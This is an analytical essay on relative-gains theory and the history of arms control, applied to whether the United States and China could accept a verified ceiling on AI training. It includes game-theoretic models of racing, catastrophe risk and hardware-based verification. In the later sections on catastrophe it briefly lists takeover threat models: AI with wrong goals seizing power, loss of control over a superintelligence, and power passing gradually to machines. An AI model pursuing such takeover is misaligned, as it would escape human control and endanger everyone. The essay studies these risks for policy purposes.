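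James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states may also refuse a deal that would benefit both because each is holding out for better terms. When states expect a long future together, threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation. For example, two countries might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot the other's down. But a long future also gives each state more reason to hold out, since both will have to live with the terms for years. If the United States and China were deadlocked over a ceiling, an onlooker could not easily tell whether they feared each other's gains or were merely haggling.

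Grieco's list of what raises *k* is a partial answer. A researcher can use it to predict, before negotiations start, that a declining power, say, will be sensitive to an old enemy's gains in weapons, and then check whether it is. Survey experiments can also measure the motive separately from the decision.

In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, researchers asked 1,733 Americans about changes to import limits. Some read that removing limits on Chinese goods would benefit the citizens of both countries. When they were also told that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more, average support fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. When the partner was an unnamed "Country X", support fell by 0.29 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro, Americans most favored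 trade restrictions when their country was losing ground to a partner that was both rich and an enemy. These results support Grieco's view that *k*, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on who the partner is.

But in the same experiments in 2018, when a policy would help Americans by hurting foreigners, people's reluctance to do harm offset their wish to come out ahead. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, in *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), kept American job gains the same and varied whether a trading partner gained or lost jobs. On average, the partner's gains or losses made no difference to support for the policy. But people who saw trade as a contest for jobs were less willing to back a policy that helped both countries.

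There is less evidence from the Chinese side. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys in the two countries and link trade tensions partly to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains.

None of these experiments estimates *k*, though an experiment could. Someone who accepts a deal that gives the other side twice as much but refuses one that gives it three times as much has a *k* between 0.5 and 1. That estimate would still describe only members of the public thinking about imports. Officials thinking about weapons might have a much higher *k*, and they would have good reasons to exaggerate it, since a negotiator who seems to care about the gap can ask for better terms.

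### When should the fear block an agreement?

Fear of relative gains is a good reason to refuse when the state has only one or two serious rivals, the agreement gives a rival clearly more, the rival could turn the difference into usable power, and *k* is large enough that the state's own gain doesn't make up for it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the fear is often no longer a good reason to refuse. For example, if the gains are equal, the agreement is still worth having however high *k* is. And if the rival can't turn its extra gains into power, there is little reason for *k* to be high.

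One remedy is a side payment. With a *k* of 1, the leader in the first example refuses a deal that gives it 1 point and the laggard 3. If the laggard hands over a third of a point, the leader breaks even. If it hands over a full point, each gains 2 and the leader accepts at any value of *k*. So if the parties can measure a deal's total gain and move it between them, some division should satisfy both. A side payment need not be money. In 1989 the United States reopened the FSX deal and obtained a guaranteed share of the production work and limits on Japan's access to flight-control software, after which the project went ahead.

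Payments are harder to arrange when a state would be giving up a technological lead. A government that thinks its survival depends on that lead may refuse any payment others could offer. It may also doubt that the payments will continue once the lead is gone.

Another remedy is to balance the terms from the start, but states can disagree about what balance means. Grieco thought they usually want gains that roughly preserve the existing balance of power. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and another has 500. If both cut by half, the ratio stays at two to one. If both accept a ceiling of 500, the first country loses its entire advantage while the second gives up nothing. A single ceiling on AI training would likewise erase the lead of whichever state was ahead, unless it was set high enough for that state to keep some of it.

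Limits that preserve the ratio reassure the leader but can alarm the laggard. If the leader and laggard from the first example shared their 4 points of gain in proportion to their starting scores of 2 and 1, the leader would get 2.67 and the laggard 1.33. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap between them would grow by 1.33 points, and a laggard with a *k* above 1 would refuse. A rising power would also object to agreeing to stay in second place when it expected to catch up.

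States may find it easier to agree when nobody knows who will gain more. Oran Young, whose work Hasenclever and colleagues review, argued that negotiators who can't foresee their own future position stop fighting over shares and look for ways to increase the total gain. Simple terms that everyone considers fair also help, according to Young. A study he directed with Gail Osherenko found support for most of these ideas in six cases, but these concerned environmental and resource problems in the Arctic, where governments had little to fear from one another's gains.

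None of this protects a state against cheating. With a *k* of 1, a state must be 75 per cent sure that its partner will comply before signing even an equal treaty, and adjusting the shares will not make it surer. Inspection can, but it may also benefit one side more than the other. If each side's experts visit the other's laboratories, those from the country that is behind will probably learn more.

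## What happened when rival powers bound each other before?

A government may refuse a treaty because inspectors would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain this rarity, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting the other side inspect anything.

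In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state watches another that might secretly arm. The watching state must have a good enough chance of catching a violation, but it must not learn so much about the other's forces that attacking or outbuilding them becomes more attractive than keeping the bargain. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

As an invented example, suppose the treaty is worth 10 points to the state that might arm, a successful secret programme is worth 40, and the programme has a one in ten chance of succeeding each year. The state loses the treaty's 10 points if the programme succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapon, or if inspectors find it first. If inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability *t*, a year of cheating loses the state an average of 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*) points and gains it an average of 0.1 × 40 = 4. The state therefore complies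 if *t* is at least one third. If the yearly chance of success is one in five, *t* must be at least three quarters.

Now suppose the inspecting state would attack the other once its inspectors could catch more than half of violations, because they would also know by then where the other's forces were weak. The two states can limit the slower weapon, with inspections that catch between a third and a half of violations, but they can't limit the faster one unless someone finds a way to inspect that reveals less.

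In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only violations, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would see cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without a treaty. That may not hold for AI, where a state that had disbanded its teams would respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that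 there would have been no war without the trade-off between verifying disarmament and keeping the regime secure. This seems too confident, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone anyway, but recordings of his meetings show Iraqi officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and members agreed not to start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions. They had 18 months to scrap their surplus ships.

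The terms roughly preserved the existing balance, which is what Grieco thought states usually want. Japan kept ships equal to 60 per cent of the American tonnage. It had asked for 70 per cent but accepted less, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) cites this as a bargain that gave each side a different advantage, since the United States had the larger fleet but Japan was stronger close to home. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a mutual limit would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan.

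The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them. Coe and Vaynman found that the British, American and French governments all expected spies and newspapers to notice a battleship, because it took years to build. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies and aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain feared that inspectors would expose how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

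Limits on smaller ships were easier to cheat on. The treaty capped a cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit how many each navy could have, so the competition moved to cruisers. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Japan's naval staff knowingly added equipment that took its Myōkō class over the cap, to about 11,250 tons.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed the gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and about 70 per cent across all three types combined. The chief of its naval staff tried to get the Emperor to block the treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, and the navy raised a sovereignty objection against Japan's own cabinet, claiming that signing the treaty violated the Emperor's right of supreme command. *The Revolt against the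 Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the officers' opposition back through the 1920s. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed the treaty.

Any member of the Washington treaty could end it for everyone, from the last day of 1936 onward, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Critics such as the R Street Institute, in *AI Dialogue with China*, see this as a case of one side escaping limits that the others still observed. They are partly right, because Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to keep their own new battleships to 35,000 tons, and the next year Japan began building the Yamato, which was over 60,000. But the three countries raised their limit in 1938, and American weakness also had causes that had little to do with the treaty. Congress had long refused to pay for a navy as large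 as the treaty allowed, and in 1939 the House of Representatives rejected money to improve the harbour at Guam, although no treaty forbade the work any longer.

### Missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves. A state that could shoot down its enemy's retaliatory missiles might be tempted to strike first, so the treaty let each side defend only two sites, and from 1974 only one.

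Maurer shows that some of the Americans behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted an advantage, though the treaty looks like a clear case of mutual restraint. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy thought American technology would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviets'. But in August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase of a 12-site system only on the vice president's casting vote. Laird then supported a low limit, so that the Soviets could build no more than Congress would fund for the United States. When Congress later seemed more willing to fund missile defence, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviets insisted on equality, and Nixon eventually concluded that they would accept nothing else.

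The same officials also got the treaty to allow research on new kinds of defence, short of testing them, and to include the usual "supreme interests" clause, which let either side leave on six months' notice. The Soviet negotiators had thought the clause unnecessary. In December 2001, after Russia refused to loosen the treaty's limits, President George W. Bush gave notice, and the treaty ended the following June. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and responded by abandoning START II, a warhead treaty that had never taken effect.

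The Soviet Union had broken the ABM Treaty with its radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the United States, by then the stronger side, was the one that withdrew. Laird's group had always meant the treaty to hold the Soviets back while American research continued. A government that is behind in AI might reasonably fear that a ceiling on training, but not on research, would hold it back in the same way while the leader continued its research until it was ready to withdraw.

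The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years and let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 on land, compared with 1,054 for the United States. American critics attacked the difference. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, answers in his Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the United States had a large and growing lead in warheads, because it alone could put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The agreement did not limit these multiple warheads, so both sides kept adding them. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls the American decision to go ahead with them a "mistake", and the Soviets began deploying their own in the mid-1970s. The freeze expired in 1977, though both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor.

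A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile forces had failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, which made it possible to count missile silos without entering the other country.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It needed inspectors because satellites could not keep track of truck-mounted missiles that moved at night. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The imbalance was smaller than it looks, because American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States.

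The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, made no progress on inspection. The United States proposed visits "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round, negotiators limited the visits and devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy had become mild enough for a deal.

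The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. American officials later said that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. In 2014 they accused Russia of a breach, which it denied, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The delay fits a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, that the United States keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. American officials had another reason to leave, since China had never joined and could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

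### The last limit expires

New START set equal limits on American and Russian strategic nuclear arms from February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia, citing American support for Ukraine, refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and the United States withheld its own data in return.

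The limits held up surprisingly well without inspectors. According to an American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. That would be a minor breach, but the doubt over whether it happened shows how much less certain American officials had become.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. This was a simple conditional commitment, and President Trump said it sounded like a good idea. But the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump called for a better treaty instead, and his secretary of state wanted China in it. A week later Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the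 United States did (Wolf, 2026, Fox News).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Before the meeting, the three governments had reportedly also discussed restricting the use of AI in nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that when the Chinese are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. China doesn't want a freeze that leaves it far behind, and Trump called deep American cuts "a hard thing". In December there were still no negotiations on new limits (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

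### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. Every member gives up the same weapons, and any member can leave on three months' notice. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until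 he visited American sites in 1991. So the lack of inspection both hid the breach and helped the people responsible believe they were only keeping up with the Americans.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss this case, but it fits their theory well. A biotechnology company's secrets are probably easier to protect from inspectors than an AI company's.

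### Did restraint pay?

| Agreement | Main means of checking | Most serious secret breach | End of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Spies and newspapers | Overweight Japanese cruisers | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan's notice |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | Soviet radar | United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I missile freeze | Satellites | None established | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty | Inspectors until 2001 | Russian cruise missile, which Russia denies | United States left in 2019 |
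| New START | Inspectors until 2020 | Perhaps a few extra warheads | Expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Vast Soviet programme | Still in force |

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that mutual limits can give both sides more security and control. Each government removed a threat it could not have removed alone, and inspectors confirmed the removal. The naval treaty had a similar effect for about twelve years, and the ABM Treaty for thirty. New START is also good evidence, because both governments stayed close to its limits even after inspections stopped. The missile freeze is weaker evidence, because both sides built more warheads.

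The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest support for the fear that a treaty will restrain only one side. For two decades, the United States complied while the Soviet Union kept a secret arsenal. The Soviet Union never gained a lasting advantage from it, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter its use. A secret AI project might leave the other side without such a deterrent.

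Most of the other agreements ended publicly. Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2001 and 2019 gave the notice their treaties required, so their rivals could start preparing. This is less alarming than secret cheating, but it is uncomfortable support for Hathaway's point about the right to leave, because these governments used that right when the limits no longer suited them.

All of this evidence has the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, since governments mostly sign treaties they can already tolerate. According to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022), Katō Tomosaburō said Japan had no chance of building the fleet it was giving up. Kissinger wrote that the SALT I totals matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its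 Past* notes that agreements to cut nuclear weapons came fairly easily once the Cold War was over.

Coe and Vaynman reduce the problem by also studying negotiations that failed. Their best comparisons involve the same governments, such as the two rounds of INF talks, or the interwar talks on ships and on aircraft. But other things changed between the two INF rounds. Most importantly, Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. An essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center before the Soviet Union dissolved blames domestic politics for most failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are hard to satisfy because each side refuses the inspections that would reassure them. That is probably true of some critics, but the Japanese officers who hated the naval ratio objected to the ratio itself rather than to a lack of inspection.

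The record shows that hostile powers can keep limits they find tolerable and can check. It offers much less evidence about whether two rivals would keep a ceiling that stopped them from building what each considers the most important technology of the age. The naval treaty is the closest precedent, because admirals in 1922 thought battleships would decide wars. But it let every navy keep a fleet, and Japan, which had accepted a smaller share, eventually found the ratio intolerable.

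Researchers disagree about whether compliance with a ceiling on AI would be as easy to check as a battleship or as hard to check as a germ laboratory. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), think a project to build superintelligence would be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI.

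Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about how armies use AI than about the largest training runs. A ceiling on those runs is a better prospect because they need big data centres that satellites can find. But companies train their best commercial models in the same buildings, so Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic that inspectors could tell a forbidden project from a permitted one by sight. Inspectors would need a device, similar to the INF sensor, that could measure how much computation a training run used without revealing the model.

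## Do relative-gains fears defeat restraint between the United States and China?

Inspectors could check a ceiling on computation with a device that measured it without revealing the model, but the leading state might still not want a ceiling. Grieco expected *k*, the weight a state gives to the gap between its own gains and its partner's, to be high in conditions much like those between the United States and China. The two are long-standing rivals, AI affects their security as well as their prosperity, and a lead in it may be easy to turn into power. A lead might also become a decisive strategic advantage, after which the other state could never catch up.

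### The case for refusing

Before one of the 2026 summits between Presidents Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute welcomed talks on AI but advised the United States to sign nothing. It argued that if the United States limited its AI companies, other nations could use the limit to catch up or overtake. Inspectors could count a navy's tonnage, but a model's parameter count (how many adjustable numbers it contains) gives little idea of what it can do. R Street would accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, which would not slow American companies. It also objected to the choice of negotiators. China had sent diplomats instead of engineers to earlier talks, and the US Treasury was to lead the American side, so finance officials might promise binding limits just to have something to announce.

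Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China's leaders want arms control for AI because American law would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the best models and the hardware that runs them, so it would benefit from "slowing everyone else down". Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as it can.

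Their doubts about verification are hard to reconcile with this plan. They say nobody can inspect or cap the hours that AI chips run, yet they want to keep those chips out of China, and they describe how badly that has gone. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If chips are that hard to track, some will still reach China, and a treaty would at least let inspectors look inside the country. But the argument about who benefits from a slowdown is stronger, because it would hold even if verification were perfect.

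### Who gains from a ceiling?

Suppose each government scores its position as its own AI capability minus *m* times its rival's. The leader has 10 units of capability, the laggard has 8, and a race would double both. A common ceiling of 10 would stop the leader and let the laggard catch up, while a freeze would keep both where they are.

Racing is worth 20 − 16*m* to the leader and the ceiling is worth 10 − 10*m*, so the leader prefers the ceiling only if *m* is above 10/6, or about 1.67. The same method gives the other limits.

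| Agreement | Leader accepts if | Laggard accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 10 | *m* is above 1.67 | *m* is above 0.6 |
| Freeze at 10 and 8 | *m* is above 1.25 | *m* is above 0.8 |

With an *m* of 1, the laggard would accept either agreement, but the leader would accept neither. It would refuse even the freeze, because a race would widen its lead from 2 units to 4. Grieco's formula gives the same choices as an *m* of *k*/(1 + *k*), which is always below 1. A leader of the kind he described would therefore refuse both agreements however large its *k*, while a sufficiently worried laggard would welcome them. This example illustrates Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion about China without assuming that China would cheat.

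The example treats capability as harmless to the state that has it. If racing can destroy the racer too, the leader's choice may change.

### How large is the American lead?

The US lead over China appears much longer in chipmaking than in AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Ahmed put the lead in models at between about six and nine months.

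Some Chinese commentators take the opposite view. According to Asia Times (2026), they believe the American government asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships are better evidence of influence than of who has the best model. But *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warned in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He gave the warning while announcing a precautionary slowdown.

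The value of a six-month lead depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, the follower soon has something comparable. If AI starts to speed up AI research sharply, six months could decide the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap is likely to give the first developer a decisive military advantage, because rivals could see a gradual advance coming and either match it or interfere. But a sudden leap would also make the race more dangerous, because it would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system.

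### Losing together

A catastrophe that destroys both states gives neither a relative gain. In Grieco's formula, if both payoffs are 0, each state's utility is 0 − *k*(0 − 0) = 0, whatever the value of *k*. Even a state that worries intensely about its rival therefore has reason to avoid a shared disaster, unless its chance of winning is good enough to justify the risk.

Katzke and Futerman use this to argue that racing defeats its own purpose. They grant the racers' assumptions that the first superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and put their survival first. A racing state would still face three dangers. Its rival may attack before the project is finished, since the project threatens the rival's nuclear deterrent. The state may lose control of the system. And whoever controls the system at home would have enough power to overthrow the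 government, or at least to ignore its checks and balances. Secrecy would not help, because a rival that can steal the research will keep pace and one that can't may use force.

They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so it should hold back if *q* is above one ninth. With a *k* of 1, this threshold rises to one third, and restraint becomes impossible only when *k* reaches 4.

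These numbers make restraint look easier than it probably is, because they assume such a large benefit from mutual restraint. The third danger, the concentration of power, may also worry decision-makers less than it worries everyone else. A president or party leader who expected to control the superintelligence might see that concentration as a reason to build it.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a cautious state races. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it continues. A treaty would change that decision only by cutting the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, so the argument for restraint has to include inspection.

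In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the game as the racers see it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In each pair of scores, A's comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it leaves out most of the danger. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and describe five ways a race could lead to one:

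- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- Somebody uses obedient AI to take over the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions wear societies down until they collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand over power to machines bit by bit.

These rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one must still answer the others. If a lone racer would lose everything with probability *c*, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *c*). Once *c* passes 25 per cent, this is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. For a state with a *k* of 1, *c* must pass 62.5 per cent for the same change to occur.

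Competition may itself raise *c*. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having people check the result. Companies then gain from using systems that nobody has properly checked, while others bear much of the risk. Governments in a race would have a similar reason to skip safety checks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice. They also wrote in 2025 that no real race was under way. That claim is harder to defend now that President Trump says "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reported in September. Their point about influence still holds, because American officials can hardly expect China to hold back while the officials themselves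 promise to win.

### A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning

The models above treat the two states as equals, but one of them is ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a model in which one state can have a lead. The paper studies processors that manufacturers could attach to AI chips, either to prove what the chips have been used for or to block forbidden uses.

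They give each state 1 point for an equal treaty. A state that wins the race gets 1.5, and a state that loses it gets 0, as do both states in a catastrophe. If *w* is a state's chance of winning provided there is no catastrophe, it should prefer the treaty if

1.5 × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1.

If *c* is 10 per cent, joining is better than racing only when *w* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values. At their own example values, such a leader would do better by racing, which is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. Joining is better if the danger is somewhat greater.

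| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | Race |
| 5% | 1.14 | Race |
| 10% | 1.08 | Race |
| 17% | 1.00 | Nearly indifferent |
| 25% | 0.90 | Join |
| 40% | 0.72 | Join |

Above one third, even a leader certain to win would join. (Aarne and Petrie state this cut-off as 1 divided by the value of winning, which would be two thirds, but their inequality gives 1 minus that figure.) Separate dangers can add up to these levels. If Katzke and Futerman's three dangers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of ruining the racer, the total chance of ruin would be about 27 per cent.

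Aarne and Petrie's states care only about their own results. To include relative gains, apply Grieco's formula to the same payoffs. Winning is then worth 1.5 + 1.5*k* and losing −1.5*k*, while an equal treaty is still worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Racing is worth

1.5 × (1 − *c*) × [*w* + *k*(2*w* − 1)].

The next table gives the chance of catastrophe above which a state prefers the treaty.

| *k* | 50% chance of winning | 60% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning |
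|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always prefers it | Always prefers it | 17% |
| 0.5 | Always prefers it | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | Always prefers it | 17% | 52% |
| 2 | Always prefers it | 33% | 67% |

When the race is even, *k* has no effect, because the hope of getting ahead and the fear of falling behind cancel out. For a laggard with less than a 50 per cent chance of winning, a higher *k* makes the treaty more attractive. Relative gains are an obstacle only for a state that expects to win, and a large obstacle for a confident leader. With a *k* of 1, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it thought a race was more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

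Better terms can sometimes persuade such a leader. If *c* is 10 per cent and *k* is 1, the leader values racing at 1.89. If the laggard gave the leader 0.3 of its point under the treaty, the leader would value the treaty at 1.3 + 0.6 = 1.9, and the laggard would value it at 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. That is still better than the −0.54 the laggard would get from racing, so both would sign. In practice, China might accept a limit that let the United States run more chips, but it has resisted nuclear limits that would leave it far behind, and its diplomats insist on sovereign equality.

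### Catching a cheat in time

The same inequality applies to secret cheating if *w* is the cheater's chance of winning after a head start. With a *c* of 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 74 per cent when *k* is 0, or above 58 per cent when *k* is 1. Governments that care about relative gains need much faster detection, because even a modest head start would tempt them to cheat.

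Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep a cheat's chances close to one half. They note that if the processors only report violations, both sides still have all their chips, so a sudden race could follow if the treaty broke down. If the processors block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a government that gets around the block gains more because its rival's chips are still restricted.

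Neither system works unless both countries trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest two processors, one made by each side, that must agree before the chip does anything. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered-with devices. Older chips without the processors would need a separate register, and a hidden stock of them could defeat the whole system. This approach is more promising than either R Street or Dodge and Hochberg allow, but it depends on equipment that the two countries have not yet even agreed to design.

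Blocking devices would also raise an unusually direct sovereignty objection. In one version, the rules on each chip expire unless designated governments approve an update, so one government could stop another's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting a smaller group extend the old rules, or having chips fall back on basic rules that still permit ordinary work. They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI research could endanger everyone and should need the consent of all the main powers. The United States and China would probably be much more willing to accept devices that only report violations.

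### When a government thinks catastrophe unlikely

The argument from shared catastrophe depends on how likely the leader thinks a catastrophe is. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent estimate partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise the survey's figure because it allowed for possible international cooperation and probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war. ABC News reported that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. Its analysts disagreed about how likely such an outcome was.

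Even a *c* of 10 per cent would not persuade the leader in the first table to accept restraint, and American officials such as Kratsios seem to put the figure much lower. The fact that a catastrophe would hurt both sides hardly matters to an official who puts *c* at 1 per cent. Such an official sees a prisoner's dilemma and may take a rival's warnings as a trick to slow the leader down, as Dodge and Hochberg do.

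In this model, whether the two countries sign the treaty depends more on the leader's belief about the risk of catastrophe than on the laggard's. A laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning values an open race at no more than 0.3, so it would sign even if it thought catastrophe impossible. If China is that laggard, signing depends on American beliefs. Chinese beliefs matter more after signing, because a government that thinks the danger is small has more reason to cheat.

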